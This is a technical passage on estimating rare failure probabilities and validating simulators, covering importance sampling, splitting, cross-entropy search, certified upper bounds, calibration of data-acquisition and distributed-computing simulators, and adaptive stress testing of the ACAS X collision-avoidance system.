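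Butler and Finelli also examine two ways to shorten the test. The first is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the improvement in reliability as programmers remove faults. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six faults. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 removals, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The second is to feed the inputs faster than they arrive in service. If a system receives one input a month and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Testers cannot speed up a flight control system's inputs much, because it receives ten or more every second and typically uses most of its computer's speed to process them.

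In a Bayesian analysis that treats all failure rates as equally plausible before the test, t hours without a failure leave a 50% chance of a failure in the next t hours. Engineers who already have good reason to expect a low failure rate can be more optimistic, but their confidence then comes mostly from that expectation. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered whether reliability growth models, models of the system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice could make up for the missing test hours. They concluded that combining such evidence raises the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not enough for the strictest targets.

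Later authors mostly accept this limit but defend statistical testing below it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, writes that testing puts an upper bound on the rate of unsafe failures, but not one low enough for aircraft electronics.

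All these calculations also assume that the test inputs resemble those in later use. If nobody used a program's maintenance mode during the test, for example, the test gives no information about failures in that mode.

### Plain simulation of a long queue

Kalra and Paddock list simulation among the methods that could supplement road tests. A simulated trial is usually faster and cheaper than a real one, but just as many trials are needed. The web service with 5 arrivals a second and a service rate of 10 shows how large that number can be.

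A busy period begins when a request arrives at the empty service and ends when the service is next empty. Suppose the engineers want to know how often a busy period reaches 20 requests in the service at once, perhaps because the service crashes at that number. Since the times between arrivals and the service times are both memoryless, the next event at any point in a busy period is an arrival with probability 5/15 = 1/3 and a departure with probability 2/3.

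Let h(k) be the chance of reaching 20 before 0 when k requests are present. Then

h(k) = (1/3)·h(k+1) + (2/3)·h(k−1),

which rearranges to h(k+1) − h(k) = 2·[h(k) − h(k−1)]. Each step up therefore adds twice as much as the one before. Since h(0) = 0, the successive increases are h(1), 2h(1), 4h(1) and so on, and the first twenty of them add up to (2^20 − 1)·h(1). This sum must equal h(20) = 1, so

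h(1) = 1/(2^20 − 1) = 1/1,048,575,

or about 9.5 in 10 million. The service has about 9,000 busy periods an hour, so it reaches 20 requests about once in 117 hours.

A plain simulation would run many busy periods and count those that reach 20. With n runs and a true probability μ, the relative error of the estimate (its standard error divided by μ) is about 1/√(nμ). A relative error of 10% requires nμ = 100, or about 105 million busy periods. A computer can simulate a queue this simple that many times, but a driving simulator that takes one second per run would need more than three years.

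### Importance sampling

Importance sampling replaces the distribution of the random inputs with one that makes the rare event common, and corrects for the change by weighting each run. If p(x) is the probability (or density) of the inputs x under the real distribution and q(x) is their probability under the altered one, the estimate from n runs is

(1/n) · Σ 1(x_i fails) · p(x_i)/q(x_i),

where 1(x_i fails) is 1 if run i ends in the rare event and 0 otherwise. An input that the altered distribution produces ten times too often gets a weight of one tenth. On average the estimate equals the true probability, as long as q can produce every input that leads to failure.

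For the queue, a good choice is to swap the two rates, so that requests arrive at 10 a second and leave at 5. The next event is then an arrival with probability 2/3. Every arrival multiplies the weight by (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, and every departure multiplies it by 2. A run that climbs from 1 request to 20 has exactly 19 more arrivals than departures, so every successful run has a weight of 2^−19.

About half of the altered runs reach 20 requests. If 52 out of 100 do, the estimate is 0.52 × 2^−19, or 9.9 in 10 million, which is 4% too high. With n runs, the relative error is about 1/√n, so 100 runs are enough to get it to about 10%. Plain simulation would need about a million times as many.

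Making arrivals even more frequent makes the estimate less reliable. If 90% of events are arrivals, 89% of runs reach 20, but their weights differ enormously. Most successful runs go almost straight up and have tiny weights, while the real queue usually reaches 20 after many reversals. Successful runs with more than eight departures account for four fifths of the true probability, but a batch of 100 altered runs has only about a one-in-three chance of including even one. Without such a run, the estimate is on average a fifth of the correct value, yet the spread of the weights suggests an error of only about 40%. With unlimited repetition, occasional huge weights would bring the average up to the correct value, but the variance of the estimate is infinite.

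Knowing the queue's rules made it possible to choose a good distribution for importance sampling. Testers also use the method on systems whose rules they cannot analyse, including vehicles and language models, but then they have to find a suitable distribution by experiment.

### Splitting

Splitting saves computation by restarting simulation runs from states close to the rare event, without changing the model's probabilities. The modeller sets intermediate targets, estimates the chance of getting from each to the next, and multiplies these chances to estimate the probability of the rare event.

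For the queue, the targets could be 5, 10, 15 and 20 requests. The modeller simulates 12,400 busy periods and stops each when the queue reaches 5 or empties. The chance of reaching 5 is 1/31, so about 400 runs succeed. The modeller copies the states of these runs until there are again 12,400 starting points, then continues each copy with fresh random numbers. From 5, the chance of reaching 10 before emptying is 1/33, and the chances of getting from 10 to 15 and from 15 to 20 are each about 1/32. The product of the four chances is again 1/1,048,575. The four stages take about 50,000 partial runs for a relative error of 10%, which is far more than importance sampling with swapped rates needs but about 2,000 times fewer than plain simulation needs.

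Splitting requires less knowledge than importance sampling, which needs a formula for the probability of the inputs. For splitting, the modeller needs only a measure of how close a run is to failure and a way to save and restart the simulation. If the simulation contains real software, the modeller must also save that software's complete state.

The queue is an easy case because its future depends only on the number of requests present. In most systems, runs that reach the same target still differ in other ways, and a few unusual runs may lead to most of the later failures. The first stage may produce none of these runs, and copying the others cannot supply them. Some versions of splitting make the copies more diverse by changing them at random. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) explains that the accuracy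 of these versions depends on how quickly the changes spread the copies across all the relevant states.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method searches automatically for a good importance-sampling distribution. In theory, the best one is the real distribution restricted to the inputs that cause failure, because every run then fails and all weights are equal. The modeller can't use it directly, because each weight would equal the probability they want to estimate. Instead, the modeller picks a family of distributions with adjustable parameters and looks for the member with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities.

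Failures are too rare at the start to guide this search, so the method begins with an easier target. For the queue, the family could be all fixed probabilities that the next event is an arrival. Of 10,000 ordinary busy periods, about 320 reach 5 requests, and about 79% of the events in those are arrivals, compared with a third normally. The modeller then simulates with this higher probability, raises the target, and refits the probability using the weighted successful runs. When the target reaches 20, the best value in the family is 0.69, close to the 2/3 from swapping the arrival and service rates.

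The result depends on the family. A single adjustable probability is enough for this queue because it can become long in essentially one way, but a system with several different ways to fail would need more.

### Underestimates without a warning

Arief and colleagues prove that overlooking one of the ways a system can fail can produce an estimate of the failure probability that is badly wrong but looks precise. In their example, a single input X has a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if X is far enough above or below zero. The tester knows only about the failures above zero and shifts the sampling distribution towards them.

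Suppose the system fails when X is at least 4 or at most −3.6, and the tester draws from a normal distribution centred on 4. The true failure probability is 19 in 100,000. Ten thousand draws will give an estimate of about 3.2 in 100,000, with a reported standard error of about 2%. The estimate is about a sixth of the true value because it includes only the failures at 4 or above, which are the rarer kind.

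The method is still unbiased in a strict sense, because about one draw in 70 trillion falls below −3.6, and its weight of more than 5 billion makes up for all the draws that do not. No feasible test will contain such a draw, so the usual check, which compares the spread of the weighted results with their average, shows nothing wrong. Repeating the estimate would give nearly the same answer and might make the tester more confident in it.

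Methods that choose their distributions automatically have the same problem. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a test case with two inputs and two separate ways to fail, with a failure probability as low as 4 × 10^−24. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of the two ways to fail. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30–40% too low. A cross-entropy search over mixtures of two normal distributions did well, but a tester would have to know that two were enough.

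A harder example in the extended version of the study has five inputs and counts any point outside a sphere as a failure, so failures lie in every direction. The cross-entropy method underestimated the probability even with mixtures of 25 to 75 normal distributions, again with small reported errors. The researchers could recognise these underestimates only because they knew the correct values, and a tester of a black-box system usually has nothing to compare the estimate with.

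### Certificates against underestimation

A guarantee is possible if the tester knows every way the system can fail. Arief and colleagues use dominating points, the most likely failing inputs in each region of the input space, which are 4 and −3.6 in the example with one input. Under suitable conditions, a mixture of distributions, one aimed at each dominating point, meets what they call an efficiency certificate. This certificate requires the estimate to be within a chosen percentage of the true probability μ, with a chosen confidence, after a number of runs that grows only as a power of log(1/μ). Plain simulation needs a number of runs that grows as 1/μ, so a failure a thousand times rarer needs a thousand times as many runs.

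Nobody can list all the dominating points for a black-box system, so Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE) is designed to give an upper bound on the failure probability instead of an exact estimate. Its relaxed certificate requires only that the result is unlikely to fall much below the true value. An overestimate is acceptable because it is conservative.

The upper bound assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if an input causes a failure, any input at least as extreme in every respect does too. In a test where one car follows another, this could mean that if the front car's braking causes a crash, braking at least as hard at every moment would also cause one. It would then follow that if the follower avoids a crash under one braking pattern, it also avoids one under any pattern that is no harder at any moment.

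The method works in two stages:

1. The tester collects sample inputs with any available method, even an unreliable one such as the simple cross-entropy search, and runs the system to see which of them cause failures. Every harmless sample shows that all milder inputs are harmless as well. Everything that these samples do not show to be harmless counts as a possible failure.
2. The tester uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of this enlarged set of failures. Since it contains all the real ones, its probability is at least as high as the true value.

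The boundary of the enlarged set is usually jagged, with many dominating points. Deep-PrAE smooths it by training a neural network to separate harmful inputs from harmless ones, then adjusting the network's threshold until it classifies as harmless only inputs that the samples have shown to be harmless. In the car-following test, this reduced the number of dominating points from 5,644 to 42. Because the neural network is a known function, the tester can find all its dominating points by numerical optimisation. A poorly trained network makes the bound higher than necessary but still valid.

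In the experiments where the true probability was known, all of Deep-PrAE's upper bounds were valid. For a ten-step random walk, they were at most 2.5 times the true probability, with relative errors below 5% after 30,000 samples, whereas plain simulation still had an error of 15% after a million. In the car-following test, the front car changed its acceleration at random every four seconds for a minute. Arief and colleagues report that 1,000 runs, taking about 400 seconds, were enough to assess whether the crash probability was below 10^−8, compared with 3.7 months for plain simulation. The true crash probability in this test is unknown, but they infer that splitting and the simple cross-entropy method underestimated it, because other methods without certificates gave higher values.

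The guarantee depends on the assumption of monotonicity. A tester working from outside the system could disprove this assumption by finding a single failure milder than a harmless sample, but could not confirm it by finding none. For the cars, the researchers looked at slices through five of the fifteen input dimensions and saw nothing that contradicted it. But the following car obeyed a short set of published equations, which is very different from the unknown behaviour of a large neural network. A driving system that slows down in thick fog could well crash only in light fog, where it keeps its speed. For such cases the researchers suggest training a transformation of the inputs that would make the failures monotone, but they leave this to future work.

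The certificate also requires a known input distribution, and the extended version requires the probability of an input to fall quickly as the input becomes more extreme, as it does under a normal distribution. If real drivers brake hard more often than the simulated front car does, the calculated bound can be lower than the real crash probability.

### A precise answer about the wrong queue

Suppose the real web service again slows down in long queues, this time from 10 requests a second to 5 when 15 or more are present. Arrivals and departures are then equally likely, so each of the last five steps up to 20 adds as much to h as the step before it, instead of twice as much. The increases add up to (2^15 − 1) + 5 × 2^14 = 114,687 times h(1). The chance that a busy period reaches 20 is therefore 1/114,687, about nine times higher than in the model, and the first queue of 20 appears after about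 13 hours on average instead of 117.

An hour's log is again unlikely to include the slowdown. The queue reaches 15 requests in only one busy period in 32,767, so an hour with 9,000 busy periods would contain 0.27 such periods on average, and about three in four of these hours would contain none.

If the engineers calibrate a constant-rate model on such an hour and simulate 10,000 busy periods with swapped rates, they estimate a probability of 9.5 in 10 million, with a standard error of 1%. The true value is 87 in 10 million. The standard error measures only sampling error, which another 10,000 runs would reduce without changing the model discrepancy. A certificate would not help either, because it would apply to the constant-rate queue.

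Rare-event methods are particularly vulnerable to this problem because they concentrate on states that the data hardly cover. Every run that contributes to the estimate passes through every length from 15 to 20. *Guided Probabilistic Simulation of Complex Systems Toward Rare and Extreme Events* (Parhizkar and Mosleh, 2021) similarly warns that paths to rare failures often lie at or beyond the limits of engineering knowledge, and that a model's simplifications can easily hide them.

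The 3/n rule shows roughly how much the engineers are relying on the model. If none of the 9,000 busy periods in the log reached 20 requests, they can conclude from the log alone, with 95% confidence, that the probability is below 1 in 3,000. The simulated value is 350 times lower, and that entire difference depends on the assumption that the service works at the same speed when queues are long. Collecting 100 queues of 15 requests from ordinary logs to test this assumption would take more than two weeks, so a burst test on the bench is again much quicker.

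## Simulators compared with the running systems they copy

The web service that slows down in long queues is an invented example, so its true behaviour is known exactly. Engineers have only measurements of a real system, so they judge a simulator by running it under recorded conditions and comparing its output with what the system did.

### The ATLAS data-acquisition system

ATLAS is a particle detector on the Large Hadron Collider at the physics laboratory CERN. It produces about 60 terabytes of raw data a second, far too much to store, according to Foguelman, Bonaventura and Castro in *Systematic data analysis-based validation of simulation models with heterogeneous data sources*. A data-acquisition system of roughly 2,000 servers and 100 network switches selects about 1,000 of the 40 million collision records each second for permanent storage. Readout computers hold the fragments of each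 record in memory while other servers fetch and analyse them.

In *Modeling Resource Utilization of a Large Data Acquisition System*, Santos describes a discrete-event model of the ATLAS data acquisition system. The model represents the analysis of a record only by the time it takes, without running the physics software. Its network has unlimited capacity and loses no packets. The parameters are the data arrival rate, the fragment size, the rate and size of the servers' requests, and the processing delay. Santos took them from ATLAS's operating records as five-minute averages.

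The simulated number of fragments in the buffers differed from the real number by about 4% on nearly all of the roughly 100 readout computers. Santos attributes this to about 10 milliseconds of network and software delay that the model leaves out. The average number of fragments present is proportional to their average stay, as in the web service's queue, so if the missing delay explains the whole gap, a fragment stays for about a quarter of a second on average. In most cases, the simulated output bandwidth was below the real value by no more than 5%, partly because the model leaves out retransmissions and the overhead of network protocols.

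Some of this agreement follows from the inputs, since the arrival rate times the processing delay roughly equals the number of fragments, and the request rate times the request size roughly equals the bandwidth. The comparison shows that the missing delays are small under normal conditions, but it is weak evidence about how the model handles congestion.

Santos also ran 24 simulations to cover two hours of operation. The results stayed within about 5% of the records except around minute 70, when data-taking stopped for reasons outside the system. The model assumes constant conditions, so it could not reproduce the change. The records contain bandwidth only as hourly averages, so the comparison could not have revealed an error in short peaks.

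Foguelman and colleagues automated this kind of comparison because a valid model may stop being valid when operating conditions change. Their tool, MASADA, extracts values from ATLAS's monitoring database, averages or rescales them into simulation parameters, runs the simulation and compares the results with the records. It can repeat the process whenever new data arrive. In a comparison covering one second of operation, the real system consistently processed 10% more collision records than the simulation. The team treated this as a scaling error to correct in the next version of the model.

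### A failure that an ideal network cannot show

To analyse a collision, a server has to request the fragments from many readout computers. The replies reach the switch in front of the server almost simultaneously and can overflow the switch's buffer. The switch then discards packets, and the senders have to resend them. Network engineers call this problem incast. Santos's model cannot produce incast at any load, however well its buffer counts match the records, because its network never loses a packet.

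In *Optimising the data-collection time of a large-scale data-acquisition system*, Colombo simulated individual packets. Engineers can make only limited changes to the real system because it has to be available for physics, so Colombo first measured incast on it and used the measurements to validate the simulation. Colombo judged the model accurate enough for studying incast and used it to try out software changes. In the simulation, three changes together brought throughput to within 10% of the ideal maximum, even under heavy traffic: limiting how many readout computers a server requests data from at once, taking incast into account when assigning work to servers, and shortening the time before a sender retransmits.

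### Forecasting the upgrade

CERN is preparing an upgrade, the High-Luminosity LHC, whose data-acquisition network will have to carry 20 times as much data. Its engineers need to choose switches years before they can test the full system. Pozo Astigarraga, Bonaventura and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Data Acquisition event building network performance for the ATLAS HL-LHC upgrade*, estimated how much buffer memory the switches need to avoid losing packets. The target was for each switch to carry 12,000 collision records a second, at 5 megabytes per record.

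The team built a laboratory network with 48 readout servers, about 8% of the 600 they expected in the final system, and tested two switches. One had 32 MB of buffer memory, and the other had 8 GB and cost about 2.5 times as much. With 5 MB records, the larger buffer allowed 14,200 records a second and the smaller one only 1,800. The switches' counters were too coarse to catch short bursts, so the team searched for the smallest buffer setting that lost no packets. They tested more than 300 combinations of record size and rate, which took over eight days.

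The cheaper switch could handle 12,000 records a second only if the records were smaller than 2.5 MB. The team had to extrapolate to estimate the buffer that the target would need, and did so in three ways.

The first was a statistical fit to the laboratory measurements. The second was a formula in which each record fills the buffer at the speed of the incoming link and drains at the slower speed of the link to one server. For records of size S arriving at a rate of f per second, the number in the buffer at once grows roughly as S × f. Each record takes up memory proportional to S, so the buffer requirement grows roughly as S² × f. The laboratory measurements followed the same pattern.

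The third, a DEVS simulation, represented packets, network protocols and switch buffers in detail, including the fixed-size cells into which the cheaper switch divides its memory. It modeled other components only by their timing, using random delays for the data analysis and drawing the readout servers' response times from distributions with parameters measured in experiments. It left out the servers' processors and memory, and represented the data only by packet sizes.

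The formula and the simulation agreed well, but the laboratory measurements differed from both by a factor of about 1.5. Since this factor was nearly the same in every set-up, the team multiplied both predictions by it. It corresponds to the scaling factor ρ in Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation. Pozo Astigarraga and colleagues suggest that it accounts for all the unmodelled behaviour of the equipment, and possibly also for errors in how the switches report their buffers. These are the resulting estimates for the target.

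| Method | Readout servers | Buffer needed (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical fit to laboratory data | 48 | 71 ± 1 |
| Formula, multiplied by 1.5 | not represented | 94 |
| Simulation, multiplied by 1.5 | 48 | 109 ± 4 |
| Simulation, multiplied by 1.5 | 600 | 115 ± 3 |

The stated margins cover only the variation between repeated measurements or runs, not model discrepancy, so the fit and the simulation can differ by 38 MB even with margins of a few megabytes. The paper concludes that the three methods agreed to within about 15%, but this can't apply at the target, where the simulation with 48 servers gives a value 54% above the fit. The simulation is probably the better guide there, because queues form as traffic approaches the capacity of the incoming link, and neither the formula nor the fit accounts for them.

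The estimates are good enough to rule out the cheaper switch, since even the lowest is more than twice its 32 MB. They would be much less helpful for judging a switch with 100 MB, because the highest estimate would fall from 115 MB to 77 MB without the factor of 1.5. The team claims that this factor is reliable only within the range of values they studied.

### Calibrating simulators of distributed computing

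Particle physicists also simulate the computers, owned by many institutions, that process the stored data. *Automated Calibration of Parallel and Distributed Computing Simulators* (McDonald, Suter and colleagues, 2024) uses a distributed file system to illustrate the choice of how much detail to include. A modeller can represent it as a single black-box server with random service times, or as many processes that read local disks and coordinate over a network. The detailed version can be more accurate but is slower to run. The simple version's parameters may not correspond to any single property of the real system, so engineers have to calibrate them instead of looking them up.

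Researchers seem to rarely calibrate simulators against the systems they copy. McDonald and colleagues examined 114 peer-reviewed publications from 2017 to 2022 that used SimGrid, a popular simulation framework. Only 10 documented a calibration, and the main contribution of 8 of those was a new simulation model.

To compare manual and automated calibration, the team used 48 data-processing jobs, each reading 20 files of about 427 MB. The jobs ran on three machines that fetched their input from either a distant storage site or a local disk cache. The team varied the fraction of files already in the cache from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and repeated the runs with fast and slow network connections, with and without an additional cache in the machines' memory. Their simulator had four parameters to calibrate: processor speed, disk speed, and the speeds of the local and long-distance networks. They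 measured error as the average relative error in mean job time across the three machines and the eleven cache settings.

A scientist who knew the system had already calibrated the simulator by hand, with errors of 18% to 274% depending on the hardware configuration. Three simple search algorithms, each given six hours, achieved errors of 1% to 24%. Most of the improvement came from the two configurations with the memory cache. For those, the scientist had assumed a cache speed of 1 gigabyte a second without calibrating it, and the algorithms found values about ten times higher. Without the cache, the algorithms improved on the manual result by four percentage points at most, and in one case did slightly worse. The remaining errors there, 15% to 24%, may come from the simulator itself, which leaves out effects such as the time a disk needs to move its reading head.

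These errors measure how well the simulator fits the calibration data. They don't show that the parameter values are right, as the results for the slow network without the memory cache make clear.

| Calibration | Average error | Processor speed (million operations/s) | Disk speed (MB/s) | Long-distance network (gigabits/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 18.5% | 1,970 | 17 | 1.15 |
| Random search | 14.7% | 823 | 17 | 21.0 |
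| Grid search | 16.7% | 1,073 | 17 | 0.27 |
| Gradient descent | 15.8% | 778 | 16 | 57.0 |

All four methods agree on the disk speed because the disk was the bottleneck. The other parameters hardly affected the results, so the algorithms could choose almost any value for them, an example of non-identifiability in a real system. The real network speed was 1 gigabit a second, and two of the algorithms overestimated it more than twentyfold. A simulator with a network speed of 57 gigabits a second predicts these jobs well, but it would fail for jobs that read a lot of remote data and do little else. McDonald and colleagues therefore consider their calibrations valid only for jobs with the same ratio of computation to data. They suggest calibrating on jobs with different bottlenecks, or comparing the start and end times of individual transfers as well as average job times.

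### More detail did not mean more accuracy

McDonald and colleagues also varied the simulator's level of detail by changing the size of the blocks in which jobs read files. Reading in blocks lets a job process one block while it fetches the next. Smaller simulated blocks are closer to the real system, whose default block size is 2 MB, but they create more events to simulate. A simulation took about five minutes with 10 MB blocks and about a second with 10 GB blocks, which were larger than any of the files.

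The coarsest version had the lowest error with all three algorithms. With gradient descent, the error was 3.1% for the one-second version and 13.6% for the five-minute version. The main reason is that the faster simulator let the algorithm try many more parameter values in six hours. Random search found good values quickly, so its errors were closer, at 2.9% and 4.0%.

A coarse model can match the measurements because its parameters make up for the missing detail. Real jobs save time by fetching and processing data simultaneously, and a simulator without this overlap can reproduce their job times if its simulated hardware is faster than the real hardware. The calibrated speeds are then specific to that version of the simulator. In one study, using the best values from a grid search at one level of detail in a coarser simulator raised the error from 8.5% to 30.4%.

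### Simulating the servers of language models

Engineers use similar simulators to plan the systems that run large language models. These models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a server usually processes many users' requests together in a batch. The time each step takes depends on how many tokens are in the batch and how much text the model has to take into account. Testing every combination of hardware, batch size and scheduling rule on real processors would be very expensive.

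Vidur, which Agrawal and colleagues published in 2024, is an early simulator of this kind. Its users first measure how long a language model's basic operations take on real hardware, at a range of input sizes. A statistical model estimates the times for sizes in between. A discrete-event simulation then passes a stream of requests through the scheduler and advances the clock by the estimated time of each batch. Agrawal and colleagues report an error of less than 9% in the predicted response times. Vidur took an hour on an ordinary computer to find the cheapest adequate set-up for LLaMA2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. They estimate that the same search on real hardware would have taken 42,000 hours of processor time.

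Vidur's statistical model is a random forest, which predicts by averaging the measured times of similar cases. Its predictions cannot exceed the longest measured time, so it would underestimate the time for operations much larger than any that were measured. Engineers can avoid this problem by measuring the largest operations they expect in use.

Heavy traffic is a separate difficulty because small errors in the service rate have a large effect on response times near capacity. If a simulator sets the web service's rate at 10.5 requests a second instead of 10, the predicted mean response time is 9% too low at 5 arrivals a second and 33% too low at 9. An error measured at moderate load therefore can't be assumed to stay the same during a surge, even if every batch takes as long as it did in the measurements.

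Simulators like Vidur predict speed and capacity, but they generate no text and cannot predict a language model's answers or actions. They represent each request by the lengths of its prompt and answer. The answer length is an input, which engineers take from recorded traffic or choose themselves. If a new model writes answers twice as long, the capacity forecast will therefore be too optimistic until somebody measures the new lengths. To predict the content of answers, testers have to run the language model itself, as they do in deployment simulation.

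### Testing predictions outside the measured range

Comparing a simulator with a running system can show that the simulator is accurate under the conditions engineers have measured. To test it under other conditions, they can calibrate it on some of the measurements and check how well it predicts the rest. McDonald and colleagues did a version of this with their cache settings, for the configuration with a slow network and the memory cache. The average error was between 20% and 52% when they calibrated on a single setting in the middle of the range, but over 5,000% when they calibrated only on runs with no files in the cache or only on runs with all files in the cache. A likely reason is that runs with an empty cache contain little information about the cache's speed, and runs with a full cache contain little about the network's.

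Two settings were usually enough to bring the error down to about 5% if they were far enough apart. The worst pair, 0 and 0.3, had an average error of 21% because everything above 0.3 had to be extrapolated. The team could detect this error only because they had measurements from that part of the range.

No such measurements exist yet for the full ATLAS upgrade. According to Gottardo and Hillier (2026), in *Optimising demanding I/O applications*, the High-Luminosity LHC will start in 2030. They also report that engineers redesigned the readout system in 2025, merging two groups of machines into one and cutting the total from about 1,000 servers to about 300. The simulated system, with 600 readout servers, will therefore probably never be built, so nobody will be able to check the 115 MB estimate directly.

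The change in the number of servers may have little effect on the buffer requirement, since going from 48 to 600 servers raised it by only 6% in simulation. The engineers can rerun the simulation for the new design. But the factor of 1.5 came from one laboratory network and one type of switch, so they would need new measurements to check whether it still applies.

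## Searches for failures of aircraft and vehicles in simulation

Engineers run the real control software of aircraft, cars and ships in simulated surroundings and search for conditions in which it fails, without looking inside the software. They use simulation because collisions are rare and they do not want to cause more. For the same reason, they have far less real data to compare with a simulation than they do for a network buffer, which carries data all day.

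### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues write ψ for the safety property that the states s = f(x) must satisfy. Testers often express it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. For two aircraft with horizontal separation d_h and vertical separation d_v, both in feet, the property could be

always not (d_h < 500 and d_v < 100).

A flight that breaks this rule contains a near mid-air collision, and a program can check the rule automatically. Each disturbance sequence also has a probability p(x), which modellers estimate from data or take from experts. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks:

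- Falsification looks for any x for which f(x) violates ψ.
- Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the x with the highest p(x) among those that violate ψ.
- Failure probability estimation looks for the total probability of every x that violates ψ.

Falsification, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure can give very different results. Suppose a pedestrian takes five seconds to cross in front of a driverless car. In each second the pedestrian keeps an even pace with probability 0.8, hurries with probability 0.1 or slows down with probability 0.1, and the car hits anyone who hurries in at least two of the five seconds. Falsification might return a pedestrian who hurries all the way, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Each of the most likely failures has two hurried seconds and three even ones, with a probability of 0.1² × 0.8³ = 0.005. The total probability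 of a collision is 0.081, about 16 times higher, because many different sequences end in a collision.

### Finding any failure

Random trials rarely find a failure in a mature system, so testers guide the search with a cost function, a number that gets smaller as a run comes closer to failure. For encounters between aircraft, a common choice is the shortest distance between them. Testers cannot calculate which change to x would lower this number without knowing the system's inner workings, but they can try changes and observe the result.

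Simulated annealing, one of the algorithms that Corso and colleagues survey, does this by a random walk. The program runs the simulation with a sequence x and records the cost c(x). It then changes x slightly to x′ and runs the simulation again. If x′ causes a failure, the search is over. If x′ only lowers the cost, the program continues from x′. If the cost rises, it still continues from x′ with probability

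exp(−β·[c(x′) − c(x)]).

If a change increases the distance between two aircraft from 400 to 430 feet, the program accepts it 74% of the time with β = 0.01 and 5% with β = 0.1. Accepting some bad changes lets the search escape from a sequence that no small change can improve when a very different sequence would cause a collision.

The method needs only a score for each run from the simulator, but it has to search whole sequences at once. With three choices a second, there are 243 five-second sequences and about 7 × 10^23 fifty-second ones. The method also ignores how likely each sequence is. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) that in many settings a search can almost always reach a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into one's lane at the last moment. Engineers learn little from such a crash if drivers hardly ever swerve like this and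 no system could have avoided it.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues' method looks for the most likely failure and chooses the disturbances one at a time. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its choices to increase the total. Here the actions are the disturbances, and the reward has three parts:

- For every step before the end, the program receives log p(x_t | s_t), the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance in the current state.
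- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without a failure, it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the first part is higher for more probable sequences. The pedestrian with two hurried seconds scores −5.3 and the one who hurries all the way scores −11.5. If the bonus is large enough, every failure scores higher than every harmless run, and the most probable failure scores highest.

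Lee and colleagues applied the method to a collision-avoidance system that they had only as a compiled program from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They could neither read nor set the program's internal state, so they controlled the seeds, the starting numbers that determine every draw of the simulator's random-number generator. For each simulated second, the search picks a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance, then returns the disturbance's probability, the miss distance and whether a failure occurred. To go back to an earlier moment, the search restarts the simulation and replays the same seeds. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that using seeds is practical because the simulator includes models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, and controlling each of them explicitly would be complicated.

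The search itself builds a tree of the seeds it has tried:

1. Each run starts from the initial situation and follows the tree. At each point, it takes the seed with the highest value of Q + c·√(ln N / n). Q is the average reward collected after choosing that seed, N is the number of visits to that point and n is the number of times the search has tried the seed there. The second term, weighted by the constant c, favours seeds with few trials.
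2. The search adds a new random seed at a point whenever the number of seeds there is below k·N^α. With the values used for two aircraft, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a search of 2,000 runs tries about 320 different seeds for the first second.
3. When a run reaches a point outside the tree, the search adds the point and completes the run with random seeds.
4. The search updates the averages along the path and saves the best complete run so far.

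The result is a list of seeds, with which engineers can replay the encounter exactly.

### Near collisions with ACAS X

Large passenger aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA developed the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) to replace TCAS, and the standards body RTCA accepted the new system in September 2018. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes and reported their findings to the ACAS X team.

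Their simulated encounters lasted up to 50 seconds. For two aircraft, the starting positions came from a statistical model of US radar data and were likely to lead to a near collision. Pilots flew at random, as in the radar data, until they received an instruction. They obeyed the first instruction perfectly after five seconds and any later one after three. The search controlled only the random part of the pilots' flying. The team also ran pairs of simulations with the same seeds, one with each system, to find encounters in which only one system failed.

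| Search | Starting situations | Situations that led to a near collision |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 22 |

The 18% in the first row is the proportion of starting situations from which the search found a failure, not the risk of a collision. Plain random simulation with the same computing time found no failures. In about 6 million random encounters from the same radar-based model, a later prototype had a near-collision probability of 1.7 in 10,000.

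In one encounter, a pilot took five seconds to react to an instruction to climb, and in that time the two aircraft crossed in altitude. The pilot then climbed as instructed, but was now below the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed the instruction too late to prevent a near collision, which came after 36 seconds. The encounter had a probability density of 5.3 × 10^−18 under the model. Densities help to rank encounters within one model, but they are not the probability that an encounter will happen.

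The three-aircraft searches found a fault in how the systems coordinate. Each pair of aircraft exchanges messages to settle which will climb and which will descend. In rare cases, all three receive conflicting messages and all three pilots are told to hold the same climb rate, so the aircraft approach each other without gaining vertical separation. The cause is in the coordination rules, not in the simulated pilots, and the ACAS X developers already knew about the problem independently of the search. This is good evidence that the search can find real faults.

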